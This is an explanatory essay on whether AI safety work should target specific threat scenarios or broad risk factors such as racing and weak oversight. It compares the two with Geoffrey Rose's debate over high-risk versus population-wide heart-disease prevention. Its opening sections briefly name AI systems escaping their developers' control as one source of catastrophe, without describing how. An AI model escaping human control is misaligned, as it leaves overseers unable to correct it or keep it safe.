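# Should AI safety work target specific threat scenarios or broad risk factors?

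## What are threat scenarios and risk factors?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including catastrophe. Money and trained people are scarce, so funders and research teams have to choose what to work on. Suppose a funder has one large grant to make. It could fund safeguards that stop AI models from helping someone build a biological weapon, such as filters that catch suspicious requests and tests of what a model knows about dangerous pathogens. Or it could fund efforts to slow the race between AI companies, on the theory that a company afraid of losing its lead will skimp on precautions of every kind, including those against bioweapons.

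The safeguards might greatly reduce one danger, but they would do nothing about an AI system that escapes its developer's control. A slower race might reduce both dangers a little, but it might also never happen, in which case the grant would have achieved nothing. People who work on AI safety disagree about which approach to favor, and their arguments are hard to follow without a few definitions.

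### Catastrophic risk from AI

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "catastrophic" for events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and reserves "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. Extinction and a permanent dystopia are examples of existential catastrophes. An engineered disease that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover from it.

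Much of the concern is about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Hendrycks and colleagues trace catastrophic AI risk to four sources: people who deliberately use AI to do harm, competition that pushes companies and states into unsafe choices, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and AI systems that humans cannot control. Deliberate misuse and loss of control are ways for a disaster to happen, while competition and careless organisations mostly make such a disaster more likely or keep people from catching it in time.

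### Threat scenarios and threat models

A threat scenario is a specific way AI could cause a catastrophe, such as terrorists using an AI model to help make a pandemic virus. A threat model adds detail to the scenario by specifying who the actors are, what steps they would have to complete, which AI capabilities they would need and how much harm would follow.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe most of a threat model for bioweapons. Their actor is a small group without state backing, like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured 5,800. The group has to design a pathogen, make it and spread it. It needs AI to provide expert guidance that its members lack, and the harm is a pandemic that could be worse than any natural one. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They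 argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic rises in proportion to the number of such people, and that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over.

Spelling out the steps shows where an argument like this could fail. The multiplication works only if lack of knowledge is now the main obstacle for most people. If the main obstacle is instead laboratory skill or access to materials, then a model that answers questions well creates fewer capable attackers than calculated, and controls on materials may be more useful than controls on the model. Researchers can test each of these steps separately, while the bare claim that AI might cause a pandemic is much harder to act on.

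### Absolute and relative risk

Absolute risk is the probability that something happens over a stated period. When a measure lowers that risk, the absolute reduction is the drop in percentage points, and the relative reduction is that drop as a share of the original risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%, and that AI-assisted bioweapons account for one percentage point of that. Safeguards that halve the bioweapons risk would lower the total by half a point. A policy that cuts every AI risk by 5% would also lower the total by half a point, because it acts on the whole 10%. The safeguards sound ten times better because their relative reduction is 50% rather than 5%, but the two percentages have different baselines. This is easy to overlook when comparing work on one threat with work on many.

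### Ord's risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord brought the term "risk factor" into this debate with *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk. The wiki entry *Existential risk factor*, on a discussion site about how to do the most good, defines the term as "a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe". A risk factor doesn't have to be capable of ending civilisation by itself. A security factor lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe.

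In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that the size of a risk factor is how much total existential risk would fall if the factor were absent for the coming century.

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guesses that a guarantee of no great-power war would remove something like a tenth of it, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. So:

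1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points.

Both inputs are one person's judgement, and there is no record of past existential catastrophes to check them against. How much that matters depends on the comparison. Ord was mainly comparing work on peace with work on asteroids, and he puts all natural risks together at around one in 10,000 per century. His figure for war is more than 150 times larger, so it could be badly wrong and the comparison would still favour peace. The case for peace is weaker against the largest named threats. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord (2024) restates the book's estimates as one in ten for AI that does not share human aims, which is six times the figure for war, and one in thirty for pandemics, which is twice the figure for war.

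The one in six already includes the 1.7 points. War would do much of its damage through the named threats. If fear of a rival leads a state to rush an unsafe AI system into service, the resulting disaster is an AI disaster, and Ord's one in ten for AI includes it. Suppose, for illustration, that pressing the button lowered AI risk from 10% to 9% and pandemic risk from 3.3% to 3%. Those two changes would make up 1.3 of the 1.7 points. Adding war to the list as a separate item would count the same disasters twice.

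Risk factors also overlap with one another. Suppose a disaster happens only when developers are racing and no outsider is checking their work. Ending the race would prevent it, and so would introducing outside checks, so each factor accounts for 100% of the risk and the two shares total 200%. As Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, the shares do not have to add up to 100%, because once one factor has been removed, removing the other no longer reduces the risk by its full share.

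A risk factor can only be as important as the threats it acts on. Ord's remarks on climate change in the same interview illustrate this. He puts the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at one in 10,000. If there were a one in twenty chance of extreme warming, and extreme warming made such an extinction ten times likelier, that would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk. But if the ordinary strain that climate change puts on governments raised the risk from AI by a tenth, it would add about one percentage point. Ord offered these as rough sketches, and his overall guess for climate change as a risk factor was between 0.1% and 1%.

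The threat of war can also do harm without war breaking out. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats international tension itself as the risk factor. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them. The profile raises a similar concern about AI, that tense relations could lead countries to neglect safety in order to get the technology sooner.

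For AI, a slightly narrower definition than Ord's is more useful. A risk factor of AI catastrophe is a condition that raises the probability of several threat scenarios at once. Racing is the standard candidate. Ord worries that competition between the largest technology companies will push AI developers into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop if a system starts to look dangerous. Neither problem is specific to one threat scenario. Another candidate is weak oversight, meaning that too few people outside a developer's chain of command, such as auditors and regulators, have the standing to find and correct unsafe conduct.

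The forum post *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* questions the distinction because the two look alike in probability theory. If war (Y) makes an AI catastrophe (X) more likely, then news of an AI catastrophe also makes it more likely that there has been a war, since Pr(X|Y) > Pr(X) exactly when Pr(Y|X) > Pr(Y). This symmetry holds for correlation, but Ord's button is about causation, which has a direction. Abolishing war could lower the risk from AI even if making AI safe did nothing to prevent war.

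The post's other point, that one thing can be both a threat and a risk factor, is harder to dispute, so the two terms are best read as names for roles. 80,000 Hours estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century, not counting the effect of international tension on other risks. An AI arms race can also play both roles, since automated weapons could turn an accident into a war before any human had time to intervene.

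Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the concept of risk factors keeps people who care about existential risk from focusing too narrowly on separate threats, but he worried that it might also lead them into generic good works. Better education, for example, is plausibly a security factor, but almost everyone already favours it, and one more person's effort may change very little.

### Broad and targeted, direct and indirect

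Threats and risk factors are features of the world. What a funder pays for is an intervention, and interventions need terms of their own.

*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, distinguishes broad from targeted ways of improving the long-term future. Broad approaches, such as better education for talented young people, rely on "unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects". Targeted approaches aim at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. The two are ends of a spectrum, and something like teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls around the middle.

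In a talk the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead drew the line slightly differently, between work on specific pivotal challenges and work on humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. The two versions come apart for AI. An agreement to slow the race between developers would help with many challenges, which makes it broad in the talk's sense. Its benefits are not especially hard to foresee, though, so by the thesis's definition it sits closer to the middle. Beckstead's own view moved as well: by 2017, according to Wiblin (2017), in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, he had become less sceptical of targeted work. (Part of the case for broad work rests on how poorly people in earlier centuries could have guessed today's problems, which is a separate argument.)

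People also tend to use "broad" for two different properties, which the wiki entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes: the number of causal steps between the work and its result, and the number of separate causal paths. Handing out bed nets against malaria takes few steps and follows one path, in which people hang the nets and mosquitoes bite them less. Promoting peace takes many steps and could reduce risk along many paths. Some writers therefore use "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps, and "narrow" and "broad" for the number of paths. AI safety work includes all four combinations.

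| | Narrow: few paths | Broad: many paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct: few steps** | A filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens | Better security against theft of a model, which thieves could put to many uses |
| **Indirect: many steps** | A campaign for a law that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders | Diplomacy towards a treaty that slows the race |

A plan is less likely to work the more steps it needs, but adding other paths to the same goal improves the odds. If a plan needs five steps to go right in turn, and each has an 80% chance, the whole plan works about 33% of the time. Adding a second plan with the same odds that fails independently of the first raises the chance that at least one works to about 55%.

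Multiple paths help only if they are separate, however. A treaty to slow the race might reduce the risk from bioweapons, loss of control and automated warfare, but all of those benefits depend on governments signing the treaty and keeping to it. If they don't, every path fails together. Much of the work that people call broad depends on a similar early step, and we can't estimate that step's chance of success by counting the paths that follow it.

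### "Risk factor" in medicine

In epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, a risk factor is a trait that predicts disease in a person, as smoking and high blood pressure predict heart disease. The term is used to compare people, and a trait can predict disease without causing it. Ord's risk factors are conditions of the whole world, and they are causes by definition, because a condition counts as one only if removing it would lower the risk. His measure is closer to what epidemiologists call an attributable fraction, the share of a risk that would disappear if a given cause were removed.

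Doctors have argued since the 1980s over whether to treat the people at highest risk or lower risk across a whole population. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called these the high-risk strategy and the population strategy. The debate is a useful comparison because the choice between threat scenarios and risk factors is similar, and because health services have tried both strategies and decades of death records show the results.

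## When does prevention do better by covering everyone than by treating those at highest risk?

Doctors learn to ask why a particular patient fell ill at a particular time. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), Rose argued that public health must also ask why a disease is so common in a population. He thought the two questions often have different answers, and that medical research had focused mostly on the one about patients.

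### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Incidence is the rate at which new cases of a disease appear in a population. Rose distinguished causes of cases, which make one person fall ill rather than another, from causes of incidence, which make a population's rate high or low.

His main example was blood pressure in two groups of middle-aged men, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied by about the same proportion within each group, probably for much the same reasons, mostly genetic. But the whole range of readings was higher in London, so high blood pressure was common there and absent among the nomads. A researcher could fully explain why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another without knowing why high blood pressure was so common in London.

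Rose's more extreme example was cholesterol. Heart disease was very common in eastern Finland and rare in Japan, and the two countries' cholesterol readings barely overlapped. A level that was ordinary in Finland could have been among the highest in Japan. Rose believed the difference in cholesterol came from national diet, especially saturated fat, even though studies within a single country had found almost no link between people's diets and their cholesterol.

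Prevention can do better by covering everyone because the hardest cause to find is one that everybody shares. Most studies of disease look for differences between people who fell ill and people who stayed well. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, Rose wrote, those studies would lead us to think that lung cancer was a genetic disease, since only inherited susceptibility would separate the people who got it from the people who didn't. Researchers could identify cigarettes as the cause because the populations they studied happened to contain roughly equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers.

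Rose also had a real example, though a less certain one. Across the towns of the United Kingdom, death rates from heart and circulatory disease were higher where the water was softer, with a correlation of -0.67 between hardness and deaths. Within Scotland there was no such pattern, because all of Scotland's water is soft. A study that compared sick and healthy Scots would have found nothing, whether or not soft water was harming them. (A correlation between towns could have other explanations, and Rose called the effect only a possible one.)

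### Many people at small risk

Rose's other argument is that, even without a hidden cause, a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. He showed this with figures on Down's syndrome and the mother's age.

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of Down's syndrome births | Risk per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
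| 30–34 | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 5% | 16% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 11% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | 34.6 |

Mothers under 30 have the lowest risk but account for half the cases. A mother of 45 has about fifty times their risk, but so few mothers are that age that they hardly affect the total. A programme limited to mothers aged 40 and over would miss 87% of cases.

Heart attacks followed a similar pattern in a British prevention project that Rose cited. About 2% of the men had both the usual medical risk factors and signs of ischaemia, meaning that too little blood was reaching the heart. Over five years, 22% of these men had a heart attack, compared with 4% of all the men in the project, but this high-risk group accounted for only 12% of the heart attacks.

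Rose himself had a low coronary risk, and had long congratulated himself on it. Then he realised that coronary heart disease was still, by a wide margin, the most common cause of death for Western men with a risk as low as his.

### What Rose saw for and against each strategy

The high-risk strategy suits the way doctors and patients already think. A smoker with a bad result on a breathing test has a personal reason to stop, and the doctor has a reason to raise the subject. Rose and his colleagues screened about 20,000 London civil servants, identified about 1,500 smokers who had other signs of high risk, and gave half of them counselling. Many stopped, and Rose thought this was because they had learned that smoking was especially unwise for them. The strategy also directs scarce staff time to the people who can gain most from it. And if a treatment has the same side effects for everyone,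 the balance of benefit and harm is best for those at highest risk.

But treating only those at highest risk requires finding them. Screening costs money, and a health service has to repeat it because blood pressure and cholesterol change over a lifetime. The people who turn up are often the ones least at risk. Screening also uncovers many borderline cases for whom there is no suitable treatment. Even successful treatment leaves the underlying causes in place, so every generation produces new high-risk people to find and treat. Rose added that the strategy asks people to eat, drink and smoke differently from their friends, which few manage for long.

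A population strategy can remove the cause itself. Using data from Framingham, a long-running American study of heart disease, Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. Such a change can also last, because individuals no longer have to make a special effort once not smoking is normal or food companies have changed their recipes.

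The main weakness of the population strategy is the prevention paradox. Rose wrote that a measure that greatly benefits a population, such as seat belts or vaccines, "offers little to each participating individual", because most participants would have stayed well anyway. This makes people hard to motivate. Their doctors are hard to motivate too, and many became discouraged when only 5% or 10% of the smokers they advised quit.

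Even a rare harm can also outweigh a small benefit per person. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. Rose concluded that two kinds of population measures need different standards of proof. Removing something harmful and unnatural, such as tobacco smoke or polluted air, is probably safe, but adding something new, such as a drug, may not be, and those who propose it should have to prove its safety. *Combating Disease Mongering* (2006), an essay on the tendency to turn healthy people into patients, criticizes doctors for accepting Rose's argument and forgetting these warnings.

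The choice is also ethically difficult, because we have reason to help the people in most danger and reason to prevent as much harm as possible, and sometimes one policy can't do both. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, Stephen John describes an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising population strategies and afterwards complained to him that a friend had been fined for driving just over 80 on the motorway. The epidemiologist asked why the police didn't go after boy-racers instead. John thinks the complaint was more than a lapse in logic, because it reflected this conflict.

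Rose expected many diseases to need both strategies for a long time and thought that the two seldom had to compete. But he gave priority to finding and controlling the causes of incidence, and saw treating high-risk people as something to do while those causes remained unknown or out of reach.

### Charlton's critique

The best-known attack on this view is Bruce Charlton's 1995 paper, *A critique of Geoffrey Rose's 'population strategy' for preventive medicine*. Charlton makes three main objections, according to a student's summary in *Fundamental ideas and basic vocabulary*, a page of UMass Boston course notes. The first is that there is no direct evidence that causes of incidence differ from causes of cases. The second is that a population is not a patient, and treating it like one only moves the conclusion from individual risk to population risk. The third is that a policy of reducing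 many risk factors for everyone would bring government into too many parts of people's lives.

Rose's examples answer part of the first objection. Migrants tend to acquire the disease rates of their new country, which inherited differences between individuals can't easily explain on their own. But comparisons between countries, or between nomads and civil servants, are indirect evidence because such groups differ in many ways. Direct evidence would require changing an exposure across a whole population and seeing whether the disease declined.

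The objection about patients is weaker. A student on the same course asked why a population's risk isn't just the sum of its members' risks, and the teacher replied that population policies try to lower the number of people who fall ill in the next generation, not treat a large group of sick people. Rose can accept that a population's risk is that sum, because his claim is that comparing members of a population with one another will not reveal a cause that has raised the risk of all of them.

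Charlton's worry about government is a matter of values, so death rates can't settle it. It applies to real policies, such as Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats and smoke-free laws in Scotland, Ireland and Italy. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* (2010), which favours whole-population measures, cites these as examples.

Buetow and Docherty argued in a 2005 paper, also covered in the UMass Boston notes, that thinking about populations harms the care of individual patients and that many public health measures remain untested. The student who summarised the paper thought it attacked a straw man, since Rose wanted doctors to pursue both kinds of cause.

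### A break-even rule

Rose showed that a population strategy can prevent more cases than a high-risk strategy. Whether it does for a given disease depends on four numbers.

Suppose that without any prevention a population would have *C* cases over ten years, and that the high-risk group accounts for a share *s* of them. A treatment lowers risk by a fraction *e* in the people who take it, and a fraction *u* of the group takes it. The high-risk strategy then averts *C × s × e × u* cases. A population measure that lowers everyone's risk by a fraction *p* averts *C × p*. Since *C* appears in both, it cancels, and the high-risk strategy averts more cases when:

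*s × e × u > p*

Treating those at highest risk prevents more cases than covering everyone if the share of cases in the treated group, multiplied by the treatment's effect and its uptake, is larger than the proportional cut in everyone's risk.

In an invented population of 100,000 people, half have a 0.1% risk of some disease over ten years, 40,000 have a 2% risk and 10,000 have a 10% risk. A treatment cuts risk by 30%, and half of the high-risk group takes it. The alternative is a measure that cuts everyone's risk by 10%.

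| Ten-year risk | People | Cases without prevention | Averted by treating the high-risk group | Averted by a 10% cut for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 2% | 40,000 | 800 | 0 | 80 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,850 | 150 | 185 |

The high-risk group has 1,000 of the 1,850 cases, or 54%, so the left side of the rule is 0.54 × 0.30 × 0.50, or about 8%. This is less than the population measure's 10%. Treatment would avert more cases than the population measure if uptake rose above about 62%. But even if every high-risk person took the treatment, it would avert only 300 cases, or 16% of the total. A population measure that cut everyone's risk by more than 16% would therefore avert more cases than this treatment ever could.

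The same numbers illustrate the prevention paradox. Treatment lowers a high-risk person's risk from 10% to 7%, which prevents one case for every 33 people treated, while the population measure prevents one case for every 540 people it covers.

More than half of the population measure's benefit also goes to the high-risk group, and the 50,000 people at lowest risk account for only 5 of the 185 cases averted. If the measure costs money for each person covered, leaving those 50,000 out would save half the money and lose almost none of the benefit. Leaving people out of a rule about how much salt goes into bread would save nothing, so there would be no reason to do it.

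The two strategies can also be combined, though their effects overlap a little. Treatment averts 150 cases, and a 10% cut in the remaining 1,700 averts another 170, for a total of 320 rather than the 335 you would get by adding their separate effects.

Anyone applying the rule to a real disease needs to know the cut in risk (*p*), which is seldom the same as the cut in exposure that policymakers talk about. In one of the models below, a 10% drop in men's cholesterol lowers their coronary events by 13.3%. The rule also assumes that the people who accept treatment are typical of their group, and often they aren't. Vinther, Jørgensen and Borglykke report in *Need to combine individual strategies with population-level strategies* (2013) that nearly half of the people invited to a large Danish heart study declined. People who decline such invitations tend to have more risk factors and higher death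 rates than people who accept.

A treatment also doesn't necessarily work equally well on everyone at high risk. *The High-benefit Approach* (2025) argues for choosing patients by how much they are likely to benefit, because some people at high risk don't respond to treatment and may only suffer its side effects. In the rule, that would mean looking for the group with the largest *s × e* instead of the largest *s*.

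### How better prediction changed the answer

When Rose wrote, doctors usually decided whom to treat based on a single measurement. For example, they prescribed a drug to lower cholesterol if a patient's level was above a cut-off. Twenty years later, many guidelines used a score that estimated a person's risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors. In *Revisiting Rose*, Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006) asked whether Rose's conclusion still held when doctors used these scores to choose whom to treat.

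They used a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults to estimate how many deaths from coronary heart disease each of three policies would avert over ten years among Canadians aged 20 to 74:

- Lowering everyone's cholesterol by 2% would avert 5,160 deaths, or 42 per 100,000 people.
- Giving statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs, to everyone with cholesterol above 6.2 mmol/l would avert 15,500, or 125 per 100,000.
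- Giving statins to everyone at high overall risk, as New Zealand's guidelines recommended, would avert 35,800, or 290 per 100,000.

Both statin figures assume that every patient takes the tablets as prescribed, but some don't. Manuel and colleagues therefore calculated how low adherence could fall before the population-wide 2% cut in cholesterol did equally well. The break-even point was 30% for treating high cholesterol and 16%, or about one patient in six, for treating high overall risk. (Dividing the death counts gives slightly different figures, 33% and 14%.)

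The two statin policies cover nearly the same number of people, 11.1% of the population for high cholesterol and 12.9% for high overall risk. Yet choosing by overall risk averts about twice as many deaths per person treated, because cholesterol alone predicts deaths poorly. A 70-year-old smoker with high blood pressure and average cholesterol is far more likely to die than a healthy 35-year-old with high cholesterol, but only the 35-year-old would qualify under a cholesterol cut-off. Two thirds of the Canadians who qualified under the New Zealand guidelines had cholesterol below 6.2. Even those with low readings of 3 to 4 had a higher risk of death than people with readings above 8 in general.

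In the break-even rule, the scores raised *s*, the share of cases in the treated group. This was useful only because statins prevent heart attacks even in high-risk people whose cholesterol is normal, so doctors could choose patients by their overall risk and still have a treatment for them. If statins had worked only on people with high cholesterol, better prediction would have identified many more high-risk people whom doctors couldn't treat.

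The scores also showed that risk was spread very unevenly. More than half of adult Canadians had less than a 0.1% chance of dying of coronary heart disease in the next ten years. Together they accounted for 0.5% of the expected deaths, so no measure aimed at that group could prevent many of them.

Treatment's advantage comes partly from including people who already had coronary heart disease in the figure of 35,800. They account for 35% of all the deaths in the model, and a health service hardly needs screening to find people who have already had a heart attack. Treating them is worthwhile, but Rose was writing mostly about people who had not yet fallen ill.

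Manuel and colleagues deliberately did not say which strategy was best. They pointed out that the choice also depends on cost, and that Canada was spending about 1% of its health budget on statins, compared with about 2% on public health measures for all diseases combined.

### Why other models disagree

Four other teams made similar comparisons. *Evaluating the impact of population and high-risk strategies* (Emberson, Whincup and colleagues, 2004) modelled middle-aged British men. *Re-evaluating the Rose approach* (Cooney, Dudina and colleagues, 2009) pooled six European studies with 109,954 participants. *The relative merits of population based and targeted prevention strategies* (Zulman, Vijan and colleagues, 2008) simulated more than 100 million Americans aged 30 or over with no history of cardiovascular disease. *The projected impact of population and high-risk strategies for risk-factor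 control* (Vartiainen, Laatikainen and colleagues, 2011) used surveys of 1,116 adults in rural Australia.

| Model | Population strategy | Benefit | High-risk strategy | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuel and colleagues | 2% lower cholesterol | 5,160 deaths averted | Statins for the 12.9% at high overall risk | 35,800 deaths averted |
| Emberson and colleagues | 10% lower cholesterol and blood pressure | 45% less major cardiovascular disease | Four kinds of drug for the 26% at highest risk | 34% less |
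| Cooney and colleagues | 10% lower cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking | 9,125 lives saved per million | A combined pill for high-risk people, 20% to 80% uptake | 1,861 to 7,452 per million |
| Zulman and colleagues | A moderate treatment for everyone | 1.87 million events averted | Treatment for the 25% at highest overall risk | 1.56 million averted |
| Vartiainen and colleagues (men) | 10% lower cholesterol, 5% lower blood pressure | 19.3% fewer cardiovascular events | Treatment of very high cholesterol or blood pressure | 12.6% fewer |

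Population strategies do better everywhere except in the Canadian model, mostly because the teams assumed cuts of different sizes. The Canadian model assumes a 2% cut in cholesterol, which is the fall that a study of 21 countries observed over ten years. The British model assumes a 10% cut in both cholesterol and blood pressure. If the Canadian results scaled up in proportion, a 10% cut in cholesterol would avert about 25,800 deaths, and treatment would need between 72% and 80% adherence to match it. Halving both cuts in the British model would lower the population strategy's figure from 45% to roughly 26%, below the 34% for treatment.

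Manuel and colleagues called a 10% cut in average cholesterol optimistic, because neither community health programmes nor large industrial countries had achieved it. Vartiainen and colleagues pointed to Finland, where average cholesterol fell by more than 20%, though over several decades. Together, these observations suggest that a 10% cut is too much to expect in the ten years that most of these models cover.

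Emberson and colleagues also made a statistical correction that favours population measures. A person's cholesterol and blood pressure vary from day to day, so studies that rely on single readings understate how strongly long-term levels affect disease, a problem called regression dilution bias. Correcting for it raises the estimated benefit of a lasting cut in the average. The correction seems fair, since a population strategy is meant to change long-term levels.

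Their results for treatment depend heavily on how high a man's risk must be before doctors treat him. Treating only the 6% of men at highest risk would have cut major cardiovascular disease by at most 11%. A 34% cut would have required treating 26% of middle-aged men with statins, aspirin and two kinds of blood pressure drug. Manuel and colleagues objected that this model leaves out people with existing heart disease, who have the most to gain from treatment. Their objection is strong if the goal is to reduce deaths from heart disease by any means, but weak if it is to keep healthy people from falling ill.

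In the European comparison, the combined pill would save about 9,300 lives per million at full uptake, so it would need about 98% uptake to match the population measures. Cooney and colleagues considered even their lower figures for the pill very optimistic, because those figures assume that no one who starts taking it ever misses a dose.

The Australian model tests Rose's original comparison more than modern practice, since it selects patients by single cut-offs for cholesterol and blood pressure. Even so, treatment sometimes prevents more events than a population-wide change. Treating women with very high cholesterol would prevent 17.2% of coronary events in women, against 15.6% for cutting every woman's cholesterol by 10%. Combining the two strategies would avert 24.1% of men's cardiovascular events, well below the 31.9% sum of their separate effects. This is because fewer men remain above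 the cut-offs after a population-wide cut, and those who do need smaller reductions to reach the treatment target.

The answer depends on how concentrated the risk is, and the evidence on that conflicts. The Danish study that Vinther and colleagues analysed followed 6,784 people for ten years and, much like the Canadian model, scored them on several factors at once. Yet more than 75% of the coronary events occurred in people with scores between zero and five, and less than 10% in people with scores above 20. The two studies measured different outcomes in different populations. The Danish participants were about 46 on average, and the study included non-fatal events. The Canadian model covered only deaths, in people up to the age of 74, many of whom were already ill. Deaths are more concentrated than first heart attacks because old age and existing disease predict them so well.

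Better tests could identify more of the people who will become ill, but the gains so far are modest. *Polygenic risk scores in cardiovascular risk prediction* (2021) estimated the value of adding genetic scores to the usual risk factors in a British population of 100,000 adults. With the usual factors alone, 5,054 future cardiovascular events would occur in the high-risk group. Genetic testing of the 23,973 people at intermediate risk would move 3,115 of them into that group, and about 357 of those would go on to have an event. That would raise the number of events that treatment could target by 7%, and treatment would prevent only some of them.

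The break-even rule leaves out harm, and Zulman and colleagues found that harm can reverse the result. In their model, treating everyone averted 1.87 million events, while treating the quarter at highest risk averted 1.56 million. But doctors would have to treat 62 people to avert one event, compared with 19 under the targeted policy. By those figures, covering everyone means treating about 86 million more people to avert about 310,000 more events, or one for every 280 extra people. If the treatment did comparable harm to even one in 280 of those extra people, it would cancel the added benefit. Targeting kept most of its advantage even when the team made the prediction tool less accurate.

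Zulman and colleagues did consider a population strategy an excellent option when it is a public health campaign with no side effects. Their version of such a campaign averted 0.75 million events, compared with 0.79 million from treating the quarter of people with the highest LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries.

A low price can instead favor treating everyone. *Strategies for Primary Prevention of Coronary Heart Disease Based on Risk Stratification* (2015) found that giving cheap generic statins to all adults in its model was more cost-effective than any method of selecting patients. It added that for people at low risk, and especially for women, the benefit has to be weighed against side effects. Rose put the burden of proof on measures like this one, which gives a drug to millions of healthy people without removing the cause of the disease.

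## What reduced deaths from heart disease in practice?

Between 1980 and 2000, the death rate from coronary heart disease among Americans aged 25 to 84 fell by about half, from 543 to 267 per 100,000 among men and from 263 to 134 among women (Ford, Ajani and colleagues, 2007, *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*). Researchers and health services have tried both of Rose's strategies since the 1970s. Many programmes achieved less than a model would predict, because people declined to take part or went back to their old habits.

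### Advice for people at high risk

The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, or MRFIT, was an early test of the high-risk strategy. American researchers recruited 12,866 men aged 35 to 57 whose smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol put them in roughly the top 10% to 15% for coronary risk. Half the men went back to their usual doctors. The other half received counselling to stop smoking, dietary advice to lower their cholesterol and, if needed, drugs for high blood pressure.

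*Multiple risk factor intervention trial. Risk factor changes and mortality results* (1982) reported that after seven years, 17.9 of every 1,000 men in the programme had died of coronary heart disease, compared with 19.3 in the other group. This 7% difference could easily have arisen by chance. Deaths from all causes were slightly more common among the men in the programme.

The trial had less power to detect a benefit than its size suggests, because fewer men died than the researchers had expected and the men in the comparison group also improved their habits. In *Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial Revisited*, Stamler, Neaton and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data, counting non-fatal illness as well as deaths. By that measure, 520 men in the programme had serious coronary disease during the trial, against 602 in the comparison group, a reduction of 14%. They chose this combined measure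 long after the trial ended, which weakens the result, although the original team had planned to record each of its parts. Twenty-seven years after the men joined, the numbers of deaths were nearly equal (2,713 and 2,735), but the programme had stopped after seven years. The programme most likely prevented some illness but had little or no effect on how long the men lived.

The Danish trial Inter99 tested what a health service would gain by inviting ordinary people to be screened and counselled. Jørgensen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of screening and lifestyle counselling on incidence of ischaemic heart disease*, followed 59,616 people aged 30 to 60 in the suburbs of Copenhagen. They invited 11,629 of them for up to four rounds of screening and individual counselling over five years, and did not invite the rest. About 52% of those invited came. The team classed 60% of those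 who came as high risk and offered them six group sessions on smoking, diet and exercise.

People who stayed with the programme smoked less and ate better after five years. After ten years, the people invited had about as much heart disease as those not invited. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of new cases in the invited group divided by the rate in the other group, was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.13. That interval makes a reduction of more than about 6% among everyone invited unlikely. Only half of them attended, so a reduction of about 11% among those who did is still possible. The hazard ratio for deaths from all causes was 1.00.

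Feigin, Martins and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty years on from the introduction of the high risk strategy*, warn against drawing strong conclusions from Inter99, because the trial offered counselling but referred participants to their family doctors for drug treatment. Vinther and colleagues, who studied participants in the same trial, concluded that society-wide policies may prevent more heart disease than treating and counselling individuals. They based this on how widely heart attacks were spread across the population, as the trial did not test any such policy.

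### Screening whole populations

A general health check combines the two strategies, since a health service invites everyone in order to find the people who need treatment. Feigin and colleagues report the results of a 2019 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. The review combined 15 randomised trials with 251,891 participants. People offered checks died at the same rate as people who weren't (a risk ratio of 1.00, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.03), and the checks had no clear effect on heart disease or stroke. However, many of the trials were old, and they tested general check-ups more than searches for people at high cardiovascular risk.

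Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of general health checks in adults*, updated the evidence with 22 randomised trials. Ten of the 13 trials that measured deaths from all causes found no significant reduction, and neither did any of the four that measured cardiovascular events. The longest, the Danish DanMONICA trial, followed 17,845 people for 30 years. The group invited to checks had the same rate of heart disease as the control group and 14% more strokes. Wang and colleagues judged 14 of the 22 trials to be at high risk of bias, so the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 22 trials.

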